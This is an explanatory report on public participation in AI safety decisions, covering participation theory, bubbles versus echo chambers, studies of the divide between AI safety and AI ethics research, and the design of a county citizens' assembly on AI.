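# Democratic participation in AI safety: exclusion, echo chambers and the evidence on outcomes

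## What does democratic participation in AI safety mean, and why do people ask for it?

Democratic participation in AI safety means involving people outside AI companies, governments and expert bodies in decisions about how AI systems should behave and how much danger from them is acceptable. A handful of developers now make most of those decisions, alongside regulators and specialist researchers. Organised attempts to involve the public were under way by 2023, when the Collective Intelligence Project, a US nonprofit, ran public exercises with OpenAI, Anthropic and Taiwan's digital ministry. The nonprofit's *Roadmap to Democratic AI* (2024) describes these exercises and what the group wanted to try next.

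In this report, "democratic" participation means having a say in decisions about AI. The word causes some confusion because people in the AI industry also speak of "democratising" AI when they mean giving more people access to it. The Collective Intelligence Project treats access without governance rights as insufficient. Someone can download a powerful model for free and still have had no say in the risks its developer took.

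### What AI safety covers, and who decides what

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks are harms to society at large, such as lost jobs or a weakened ability to make one's own choices. Who seems to have a stake in AI safety depends partly on which risks it includes, and the list changes. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2026 edition leaves to other assessments.

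Four decisions in AI safety matter most for participation. One is what rules a model should follow. Developers write detailed specifications of how a model should behave, and their staff train and test the model against them. They have to decide, for example, whether a chatbot should help with something that is legal in one country and a crime in another. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the people making these choices work in teams much less diverse than the world's population, at firms with profits to consider.

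Another decision is how much risk to accept. Older dangerous industries set numerical limits. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail, but someone still has to decide how many deaths are too many.

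AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, meaning levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. Scores for seeking outside guidance or public input about risk tolerance were almost all zero. The study covers only written commitments, so a company could be consulting people without mentioning it.

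Participation could also cover when to release a model and, more broadly, how fast to develop the technology. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing, and that it was often unclear who would make the final decision. Several companies also measured their risk against that of competitors, which would let standards slip across the whole industry at once. A company can invite the public to help write its chatbot's rules, but the pace of development is harder to open to participation because no single company sets it.

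### Ways of taking part

A participatory process is any organised way for people outside the deciding body to influence a decision. These processes differ a great deal, and people mix up their names.

A *consultation* invites comments from anyone, but the deciding body may ignore them. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares three consultations on AI policy held by the governments of the United States, Colombia and Australia.

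*Deliberation* is more demanding. *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (McKinney and Chwalisz, 2025) defines it as weighing evidence together to reach a shared decision. Participants have to give reasons for what they want the group to do and listen to one another with respect. A jury arguing over a verdict is an everyday example.

*Aggregation* combines separate votes or rankings into one result, without a conversation. On the online platform Polis, people vote on short statements and add their own, and algorithms group the responses. McKinney and Chwalisz consider this closer to mapping opinion than to deliberation, though they think it can usefully feed into a deliberative process.

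*Sortition* is the selection of participants by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group matches the population on chosen traits. If a quarter of a country's adults live in rural areas, an organiser drawing 100 names would keep 25 places for them. A *citizens' assembly* combines sortition and deliberation. Its members learn about an issue from experts and affected people, discuss it with help from trained facilitators, and make recommendations. The Basque Country had no such assemblies in 2020, but by 2025 it had both one-off and permanent ones at local and provincial level.

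The way people are consulted can change what they say they want. Sherry Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) described repeated surveys in which poor American mothers ranked small playgrounds as their top wish. Most of the women had answered without knowing what other options they had. Arnstein argued that playgrounds might have ranked lower if the women had known that free health insurance was possible. Counting their answers more accurately would not have made up for this missing information.

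### Being heard and holding power

Arnstein wrote mainly about power. She had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme to renew poor urban districts, and had seen many meetings that changed nothing. Her ladder has eight rungs, ordered by how much participants can determine the result.

Arnstein classed the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, as non-participation because officials use them to win people's support or correct their attitudes. She classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because people receive information, give opinions or sit on advisory boards while officials keep the right to decide. Citizens first gain power at the sixth rung, partnership, where they negotiate with officials and share decisions. With delegated power they hold most of the seats or a veto, and with citizen control they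 run the programme.

Two of her cases show the gap. At a meeting in New Haven, officials told 300 residents that the meeting was "participation in planning" and asked for a show of hands on whether they favoured a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application and rewrote its section on participation. They gained five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own staff and organisers, and the power to hold up plans until the city had negotiated with them.

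On this ladder, a citizens' assembly whose advice a company may decline ranks as placation, however well its members deliberate. That seems right as a statement about power, but the ladder leaves out the quality of the discussion. Arnstein listed other limits, including that neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc and that a realistic ladder might need 150 rungs. She also took seriously the objections to community control, including cost, inefficiency and conflict with professional standards. The last objection is a strong one when the subject is as technical as AI.

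Critics call it *participation-washing* when an organisation presents a process as participatory but gives participants no real influence. Ziosi and colleagues report a related worry about "pluralism washing", where a developer may use technical methods to balance competing views inside a model without addressing who holds power over it.

### Five meanings of "scale"

Advocates often say that AI will make it possible to deliberate "at scale". McKinney and Chwalisz find the phrase too vague to be useful and distinguish five meanings.

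| Dimension | What increases | Purpose, according to McKinney and Chwalisz |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling out | The number of people in one process | Better representation and legitimacy; benefits for more people |
| Scaling up | The level of government, up to the global | Filling gaps in democracy and knowledge in global governance |
| Scaling across | The number of processes, in government and elsewhere | Wider engagement |
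| Scaling deep | The process's impact, through permanent institutions and ties to public debate | Real influence and a redistribution of power |
| Scaling in | The quality of deliberation | Inclusion, transparency and trust |

Scaling out and scaling deep can conflict. An online process with 100,000 participants has scaled out, but it hasn't scaled deep if nobody with authority reads the result. McKinney and Chwalisz worry that much of the current effort goes into increasing the number of participants, and that people who never meet in person will not build the understanding that makes deliberation worthwhile. They don't oppose larger processes, and they cite research suggesting that these can lead to more reflective voting. But software helps less with scaling deep, which depends on long negotiation with officeholders.

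### Why people ask for it

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers and practitioners and gives several reasons for bringing collective input into safety work. The three most important to the wider argument are legitimacy, knowledge and accountability. These are separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

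The argument from legitimacy is that people affected by AI systems should have a voice in how others build and oversee them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) ties legitimacy to whether people can recognise and anticipate how they are governed, and recommends that authorities publish what the public proposed, what changed and why. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) sets a stricter test. It reserves its top grade for arrangements that a legislature has authorised after deliberation, so a company could run an excellent citizens' assembly and still not earn that grade.

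Evidence that participation works would include a published record of the changes it led to and surveys showing that people accept the resulting decisions as legitimate. The most informative respondents would be people who took no part and disliked the outcome, since participants who got what they wanted have an easy reason to approve. However, *Lost in Translation* reports polling in which people preferred that the companies developing AI regulate it. If that preference is widespread, more participation may not make decisions seem more legitimate.

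The argument from *knowledge* is that developers lack information that other people have. François and colleagues mention that developers have missed local context, unintended consequences and failures in real use. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, and the planners agreed to work on credit institutions instead. Consultation improved the plan, even though it is two rungs below citizen power on Arnstein's ladder.

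One could test the claim for AI by checking whether participants found harms or options that the developer's own staff had missed, and whether those findings held up. How fair the process felt doesn't matter for this test, and the group doesn't have to be representative, since fifty nurses may learn more about a medical chatbot's failures than a thousand people chosen at random.

*Accountability* means making the people in charge answer for what they do. Companies have incentives that conflict with safety, and pressure from outsiders can counter those incentives. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows three conditions from the scholar Mark Bovens, all of which accountability requires: information has to reach an outside forum, the forum has to be able to debate the conduct, and its judgment has to have consequences. Most consultations would have difficulty meeting the third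 condition.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that a public that helps write a model's rules before release also needs a way to raise problems together afterwards, just as citizens in a democracy can withdraw their consent from a government in office. A case where outsiders objected and a company had to explain itself or reverse course is stronger evidence of public influence than a case where a company adopted a recommendation, because the company may have planned to do the same thing anyway.

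### Exclusion, bubbles and echo chambers

All three arguments weaken if the process leaves out the people it is meant to include. *Exclusion* here means the absence of affected people or their views at any stage: invitation, discussion, summary or decision.

Arnstein's account of Model Cities has examples of most of these. At the invitation stage, the residents who took part came more from the upwardly mobile working class than from the unemployed or the young, and most didn't know they could claim back the cost of babysitting and transport. In a discussion in Providence, black residents asked why four of six planned playgrounds were going to the white district. An official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot. Most of them could not follow it, but the group endorsed the plan. At the decision stage, city councils kept a final veto. Exclusion in the summary is easier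 to miss, because whoever condenses thousands of comments into ten points can drop a view that only a few people hold. Attendance figures would show who came, but not whether they could follow the discussion, influence the decision or have their views included in the summary.

A group can also shut out views without anyone choosing who takes part. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that researchers have used "bubble" and "echo chamber" so loosely that their findings are sometimes impossible to compare. The most influential attempt to clarify the terms is the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020).

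An *epistemic bubble* is a group that does not hear outside views because its sources leave them out, whether or not anyone intends it. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from professors of aesthetics, who are reliable and would keep him well informed about opera, but he would miss his country's slide into fascism. An *echo chamber* is a group that hears outside views but has learned to distrust the people who hold them. Its members trust each other unusually highly, and to belong they must share certain beliefs, including reasons to discount everyone else.

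Bubbles and echo chambers therefore need different remedies. Members of a bubble have no prior reason to dismiss a newcomer, so hearing the missing voices can be enough. In an echo chamber, hearing them may backfire. If a leader has told followers that outsiders will call them deluded, each outsider who does so confirms the prediction and increases their trust in the leader. People can read the other side's news every day and believe none of it, so Nguyen argues that data showing people read news from across the political spectrum are evidence against bubbles but not against echo chambers.

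Nguyen accepts that distrust isn't always a mistake. An opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany had good reason to discount most of what others said. And everyone relies on specialists they cannot check, so the problem arises when people's trust no longer depends on who is reliable. Nguyen thinks a relationship with an outsider can help. His example is Derek Black, whose father raised him to lead the American white nationalist movement. At college a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners, and Black slowly came to trust him and eventually left the movement.

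The right process for participation in AI safety therefore depends on whether people are in a bubble or an echo chamber. If AI developers are in a bubble, an open consultation or a more varied panel could help. If some of them are in an echo chamber, they can read thousands of public comments and find the ignorance they expected. Likewise, members of the public who believe that every AI expert is in the industry's pay will take an expert briefing as more proof. Putting such people in a room with others who already agree with them is also risky, because like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they talk, an effect called group polarisation. Building trust between opponents takes longer than a comment period allows, and probably requires giving outsiders some control over the agenda.

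## Who is left out of AI safety now, and is the field an echo chamber?

People who call AI safety an echo chamber usually mean that its researchers have similar backgrounds, read the same forums and work mostly with each other. In Nguyen's terms, that is a bubble, and the field would be an echo chamber only if its members also distrusted the outsiders they hear. Researchers have counted papers, co-authors and conferences in some detail, which can reveal a bubble, but there is much less evidence about whether the field's members trust outsiders.

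Who is left out of AI safety depends on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a simple definition under which any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. A study of racial bias in hiring software would qualify. They argue that this definition is in tension with how safety researchers and organisations talk. Most people who count papers on these topics treat safety and "AI ethics" as separate fields. They use "safety" roughly for work on controlling highly capable systems and preventing catastrophes, and "ethics" for work on discrimination, loss of privacy and other harms from systems already in use.

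### How the field grew its own institutions

*Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines four places where the field forms its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It argues that several overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. This community's main ideas come from effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good), longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) and the study of threats to human survival.

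They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a club that reads books on superintelligence, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum papers on how to make them safer. The student notices only later that the same community is shaping what journalists and policymakers think about AI. Money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried helped the community grow. In 2022 he funded many of its projects through the FTX Future Fund, which dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt.

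A person could follow that path for years without needing to read a sociologist and without being warned against sociologists, which is evidence for a bubble. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately studied only one community, so they can't show that AI ethics, or any other young field, recruits differently.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers who built the field outside universities avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths, perhaps including independent checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an outside replication, audit or adversarial test of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share citing such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations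 in substance, which would be surprising if the field had closed itself to doubt.

### Two networks, and the people between them

The best-known measurement of the split is Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). They used keyword lists and then a language model to narrow 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 to 6,442 on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as "pure" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" otherwise. They labelled authors in the same way and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

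Roytburg and Miller's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stay inside one camp, compared with about half if the pure authors had paired up at random. But the 83.1% seems to leave out ties that involve mixed authors, who are 51% of the people in the network. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties are with other safety researchers, and that 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties are with other ethics researchers. Those shares imply about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between the two. That puts 4.9 of every 5.9 ties inside one camp, which is already 83% without counting any ties that involve a mixed author.

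Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking someone in AI safety to someone in AI ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared on 58.0% of those chains, and the top 5% appeared on 88.1%. They conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the shares were still 52.9% and 86.4%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, and little of it from the divide between the fields.

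Among pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. The two groups are therefore modestly further apart than would be expected by chance.

Specialists in every science tend to work with each other. Heart surgeons, for example, mostly publish with other heart surgeons, and this isn't taken as a sign that they distrust epidemiologists. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with randomised versions of itself, which shows that the separation isn't due to chance but not that it's unusual. Comparing it with the separation between two neighbouring specialities, such as computer vision and language processing, would be a better test of that. Roytburg and Miller also note that co-authorship misses other kinds of exchange, such as reading each other's work.

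### Whose experience the research records

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, analysed 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and identified 4,226 as ethics research and 2,182 as safety research. Safety research grew from 0.5% of all papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics research, with 1,282 papers to 1,213.

| Share of papers, according to Silva and Oduro | Safety | Ethics |
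|---|---|---|
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Study people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |
| Appear at machine-learning or language-processing conferences | 97.1% | 65.8% |

Some of these contrasts are partly a result of the method. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as ethics, safety, reliability or general machine learning. A second pass removed papers that covered safety or ethics only as a side note. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety, modelled on AI companies' own safety policies, because those policies determine which risks trigger action. Their rules normally class a paper on social bias in a language model as ethics, which lowers the share of safety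 papers that mention harm to people and raises that share among ethics papers. They acknowledge that the classification of race research as ethics is "partly true by construction", and they base their argument on other measures, such as how often safety papers mention race.

Silva and Oduro define "AI safety" differently from Roytburg and Miller, so the two studies mostly describe different papers under that name. When Silva and Oduro matched the two sets of papers, they found that the teams agreed on 81% of the ethics papers, but only 27% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety were in Silva and Oduro's safety class.

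Errors by the language model could also affect the results. One author checked 131 labels on which two models had disagreed, and sided with the study's model in 73% of cases. Nobody checked for any papers that both models had mislabelled in the same way. The models also saw only abstracts, so they would miss a small user study mentioned only in the body of a paper.

Machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers and 97.5% of all papers in the sample, so the safety figure doesn't show that safety researchers avoid ethics conferences. Ethics research is unusual in having a third of its papers at three small conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, add that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own.

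Other results depend less on how the papers are classified. Silva and Oduro recorded the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their class. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Several of the rest had found that safety measures, including toxicity filters and alignment training, harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A filter's developers would presumably want to know that it wrongly flags how some people speak, but they may never find this work if they look for safety papers. This is a bubble with practical consequences, and it supports the argument that outsiders know things developers don't.

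Only about 1% of safety papers study people, and cost is a more ordinary explanation for this than hostility. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in safety, ethics and governance and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more research with people than they were doing. They named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by funding. One interviewee had abandoned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

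Prestige is also a factor. Technical researchers valued human studies less than social researchers did and collaborated least across disciplines. One woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research.

A field could run many studies on people and still exclude them from decisions. Participants in an experiment supply data but have no say in what the researchers ask or what a company does with the answers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison comes closer to measuring participation. In their collection of 3,550 papers, only those on the ethics side mentioned participatory methods. Such work is uncommon in ethics too. Silva and Oduro found just 94 ethics papers, about 2%, whose main topic was participatory or community-centred design.

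### Is safety research narrower than it looks?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also provide the best evidence against the view that the field is preoccupied with extinction. They compared 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 laboratories and research groups, with 1,770 from the two main ethics conferences. The most common risks in the safety papers were mundane: poor modelling choices, systems that work only on the data used to train them, and unreliable benchmarks. Papers in both fields raised concerns about opaque models, weak governance and malicious use. Silva and Oduro likewise found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers covered AI control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This count understates the work on catastrophic risk, because they left out preprints, company reports and blogs, where much of it appears.

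Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of AI safety and AI ethics papers had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. If the convergence is real, safety researchers are unlikely to be a closed community, though a wider range of topics doesn't mean that a wider range of people chose them.

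### Missing countries

Geography is probably the most obvious form of exclusion. In its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*, the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven international governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Seven countries had joined all seven, while 118, most of them in the global South, had joined none. A newer UN dialogue, open to every member state, is one attempt to include them. The count doesn't measure whether governments consulted their citizens before signing.

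Research is similarly concentrated. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a research community dominated by white and Asian English-speaking men, though the data it cites are several years old and cover AI research in general. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 91% of respondents were in North America or Europe, but the team recruited mostly through one conference, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

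Casper and colleagues use India to explain why it matters who is left out. Western discussions of fairness often concentrate on race and gender, but India has 22 official languages, more religious conflict and a history of caste. A model that discriminates by caste could pass a bias test designed around American categories. The critics of AI safety also pay little attention to non-Western perspectives. Only 42 of the 4,226 ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample, about 1%, focused mainly on the global South or decolonial perspectives.

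Officials and researchers from rich countries can exclude people from other countries without distrusting them, simply by meeting without them. Invitations, travel money and translation could therefore help a good deal, provided they are offered before the agenda is set.

### Evidence of distrust, on both sides

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists what each camp says about the other's honesty, and this list is the closest thing to evidence of an echo chamber. The list followed a public quarrel in 2023 over an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but a number of ethics researchers attacked it for focusing on speculative dangers and ignoring harm that the industry was already causing.

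Much of what Bristow and colleagues list is ordinary disagreement. Ethics researchers think the predictions of uncontrollable AI lack evidence, and safety researchers think their opponents dismiss the danger without good arguments. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the organisation behind the letter, was ranking risks when he said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". This ranking can have the same effect as distrust, because someone who accepts it may see no point in reading about biased face recognition. But a good argument about probabilities could still change their mind.

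Other complaints are about the people. Some ethics researchers say that concern about AI extinction is rooted in eugenics, or compare it to a religion. Some safety researchers have described their critics' concerns as "pet issues" or as arguments about status. A newcomer who learns these descriptions first has a reason to discount the other side before hearing it, which is the mechanism Nguyen describes. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call efforts to discredit the other side, the extreme version of this, "radical confrontation", and think they drive away newcomers and people with mixed views. Their other three categories of engagement are avoiding the dispute, working side by side without engaging, and looking for shared problems while being open about differences.

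Silva and Oduro's own paper shows how hard it is to identify an echo chamber. They argue that the neglect of racism follows from the safety community's intellectual roots, which they connect to eugenics. A reader who believed this could dismiss any reply from a safety researcher as a product of the same roots. Yet Silva and Oduro also give opponents the means to prove them wrong, which people in an echo chamber don't usually do. They stated which results would contradict their expectations, and they plan to publish their data and labels so that others can contest them.

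Some of the distrust may also be justified. Bristow and colleagues report that companies punished some researchers for raising ethical problems, and that several of the same companies now at least profess to share the safety camp's concerns. A researcher who has seen a colleague lose a job that way has reason to distrust company-funded safety work, but not to distrust everyone who worries about losing control of AI.

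The interviews by Bo and colleagues are more encouraging, with limits. Two of the 17 interviewees described the camps as sharing goals or ways of thinking while differing in method. One of the two said the hard part was finding the right people to talk to, a difficulty one would expect in an echo chamber. But a technical researcher suspected the safety community of prejudice against work from traditional academia. The interviewees were volunteers, many recruited through a conference created to bring safety and ethics together, so people who wanted nothing to do with the other camp were unlikely to be among them.

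None of these researchers measured trust directly. A study could do so by showing safety and ethics researchers the same argument and varying only the author's affiliation. If their ratings fell whenever the author came from the other camp, that would be evidence of an echo chamber, both in the field and among its critics. For now, the evidence for a bubble is fairly good, but the case for an echo chamber rests mainly on statements by the most outspoken people.

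Researchers who publish in both camps may matter most for public participation. Bristow and colleagues use the term "surprising validators" for people whose views cut across a divide and who help each side understand the other. If each camp would discount experts chosen by its rival, an organiser looking for speakers to brief a citizens' assembly could start with the 2,328 researchers whom Roytburg and Miller found publishing in both.

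## How is a citizens' assembly on AI put together, and who still stays away?

Open consultations mostly attract people who already follow the subject. A citizens' assembly is meant to reach everyone else by inviting people at random and, in many cases, paying them to come. Wichowsky (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies*, gives the usual size as 30 to 150 people. An assembly can lose people at every step from the invitation to the final vote, but loses most of them before the first meeting.

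Snohomish County, an area north of Seattle with more than 870,000 residents, held an assembly on AI in May and June 2026. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026) reports that two county councillors, a Republican and a Democrat, proposed the idea and the council approved it by three votes to one. Civic Genius, a programme of the nonprofit National Civic League, ran the meetings with money from five foundations. Members considered how the county government should use AI in its own services, which is a much narrower question than how companies should build it. But they still had to decide how many errors to tolerate and when a human should have the final word, questions that AI developers also face.

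### Who gets a letter, and who answers it

Civic Genius mailed 15,000 invitations. It found the addresses by combining the voter file with tax records, according to *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article based largely on interviews with the organisers and councillors. A tenant who isn't registered to vote may be on neither list, and non-citizens can't register. The organisers knew about this problem and hand-delivered about 250 more letters to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. Those letters were less than 2% of the total.

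Most people who get such a letter ignore it. The same article puts the response rate in some other countries as high as 15% but gives no figure for Snohomish, and neither does the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The organisers had 40 seats to fill, or one seat for every 381 letters. *Inside Lexington’s unusual experiment in citizen-led governance*, from lexingtonky.news, reports that staff in Lexington, Kentucky, sent 11,500 letters for 36 seats, or one seat for every 319 letters. Organisers want many more volunteers than seats, so these ratios aren't response rates, and without the number of replies nobody can tell how unusual the volunteers were.

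Jury service gives a rough idea of who stays away. HeraldNet's *Snohomish County absent from study concluding jurors tend to be white* cites a 2021 survey of jury pools in Snohomish and two neighbouring counties. Respondents had an average household income above $100,000, compared with $86,000 in Snohomish County as a whole. Part of the gap probably arises because the survey included King County, which contains Seattle and is richer. But people can decline an assembly invitation more freely than a jury summons, so an assembly's volunteers are probably less typical of the public than jurors are.

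Pay and childcare are the main remedies. Each member in Snohomish received $500 for about 40 hours, and KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the organisers also provided childcare. This probably allowed some parents to attend, as well as people who couldn't otherwise have afforded the travel. But the pay works out at about $12.50 an hour, less than Washington State's minimum wage, so a shop worker who gave up three weekends of shifts would have lost money. Weekend meetings also suit office workers better than nurses or waiters, and childcare doesn't help someone who needs a replacement carer for a parent with dementia.

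Language barriers are harder to remove at the meeting itself, because a person who can't read the invitation won't know to ask for an interpreter. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly* reports that pupils in the public schools of Everett, the county's largest city, speak more than 50 languages. KNKX does not mention interpreters.

It would be useful to know how many people each of these measures brings in. Every member in Snohomish got the same payment, so we can't tell from that assembly how many came because of it. An organiser could test this cheaply by offering $500 in half the invitation letters and $1,000 in the other half, chosen at random, and comparing who replied. Lukensmeyer (2026), in *Democracy in Practice*, concludes from three American cases that people are ready and willing to take part in well-designed processes. That may well be true of many people,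 but the willingness of those who came is weak evidence about people who threw the letter away.

### What quotas fix

Once people have volunteered, a second lottery fills the seats. Volunteers report traits such as age, race and neighbourhood, the organiser sets a target for each trait, and software searches for panels that meet all the targets. In Montrose, Colorado, the nonprofit Unify America generated 1,000 possible panels of 64 people, each matched to the county on six traits, according to New America's *Comparing Citizens’ Assemblies across the United States*. An organiser can then draw one panel at random, so that nobody handpicks the members. Lexington's organiser, CivicLex, also counted people's ties to CivicLex as a trait, which should keep its supporters from being overrepresented.

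Quotas are necessary because small panels can miss small groups by chance, even when everyone invited accepts. If a group makes up a share *p* of the population and the organiser draws *n* people at random, the chance of drawing nobody from the group is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. For a group that is 2% of the population and a panel of 40, this is 0.98 to the power 40, or about 45%.

| Group's share of the population | Chance of no members among 29 | Among 40 | Among 150 | Among 1,000 |
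|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 67% | 22% | Under 0.01% |
| 2% | 56% | 45% | 5% | Under 0.01% |
| 5% | 23% | 13% | 0.05% | Under 0.01% |

Unequal response rates make this worse. If people in the 2% group answer invitations half as often as everyone else, they make up only about 1% of the volunteers, and the chance that a panel of 40 has none of them rises from 45% to 67%. A larger panel reduces the effect of chance but doesn't correct this bias, since a panel of 1,000 would still have about ten members of the group instead of 20.

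A quota solves both problems for the trait it covers, as long as at least one person from the group volunteers. It can't correct for traits nobody asked about. The Snohomish panel matched the county on age, gender, race and geography, but KNKX found that many members arrived with strong views for or against AI. The county as a whole may feel just as strongly, or the letter may have attracted enthusiasts and opponents in particular. An organiser could check by asking volunteers the same question about AI as a general survey, and could correct any imbalance by adding their answers to the quotas.

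A small panel also cannot match combinations of traits very well. Six traits with four categories each give 4,096 combinations, about a hundred times the number of seats. A panel could have the right number of women and the right number of rural residents and still have no rural women. Even with a perfect match, members may differ from others in their group, because a single parent who volunteers for three weekends of policy discussion is probably not a typical single parent.

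### Why one seat is not a voice

A group that makes up 2% of the population is entitled to 0.8 of a seat on a panel of 40, which in practice means one seat, and the person who fills it may drop out. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents deliberating in Snohomish, which matches the number selected, but 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final recommendations. If everyone had been equally likely to drop out, a group with one seat would have had about a 28% chance of ending up with nobody, and a group with two seats about an 8% chance.

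A person who does stay would still miss the discussion at four of the five tables at any moment, because the organisers planned for five tables of eight. Moving people between tables helps. If seats were reassigned at random each round, a member of a full panel would share a table with about 45% of the others after three rounds and about 86% after ten.

Smaller groups give each person more time to speak. In an hour's discussion, each person has 90 seconds in a group of 40, seven and a half minutes at a table of eight, and half an hour in a pair. Civic Genius used all three sizes. It had people write down their ideas and share them with one partner first because, its director Jillian Youngblood explained, not everyone is ready to speak in a big group. It also employed eight facilitators, roughly one for every four members present, a ratio that would be expensive to copy for a thousand people.

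Speaking time doesn't solve the problem of being the only member from a group. A single Deaf member might have to explain what Deaf residents need from an emergency line with nobody to correct or support them, and the other members might mistake one person's preferences for the whole community's. Two or three people from the same group can disagree in front of the rest, so the panel learns more.

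### Briefing, drafting and the limits of the question

The first weekend was mostly for learning. Members heard from academics, people from technology companies and a former prime minister of Norway, and saw a list of AI tools the county already used, including number-plate cameras and a system that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. Some were annoyed that the county had chosen these tools without them. One witness, Al Hleileh, runs Civic Marketplace, the company that sponsored *A New Way to Hear from the Public*. Hleileh recalled there that members asked who would be accountable if an algorithm influenced a decision about someone's benefits, and whether that person would ever know, and contrasted this with the questions government technology staff usually ask about vendors and procurement. Hleileh has a commercial interest in the subject, but the example supports the argument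 that outsiders notice different things.

No county employees spoke to the assembly. Several members wanted to hear from the people whose work they were writing rules for, and Councillor Nate Nehring had recommended sending staff from the IT department. The county's communications director told KNKX that the executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. That concern is reasonable when members are drafting, but staff could have answered factual questions in public and then left the room.

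On the second weekend, members acted out situations such as a heart attack victim's call to an unhelpful automated operator. Then they posted draft rules on the walls for others to annotate. One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred 5%. They had little basis for choosing a number without knowing which system it was for, since a 5% error rate may be acceptable for transcribing speech but far too high for dispatching ambulances.

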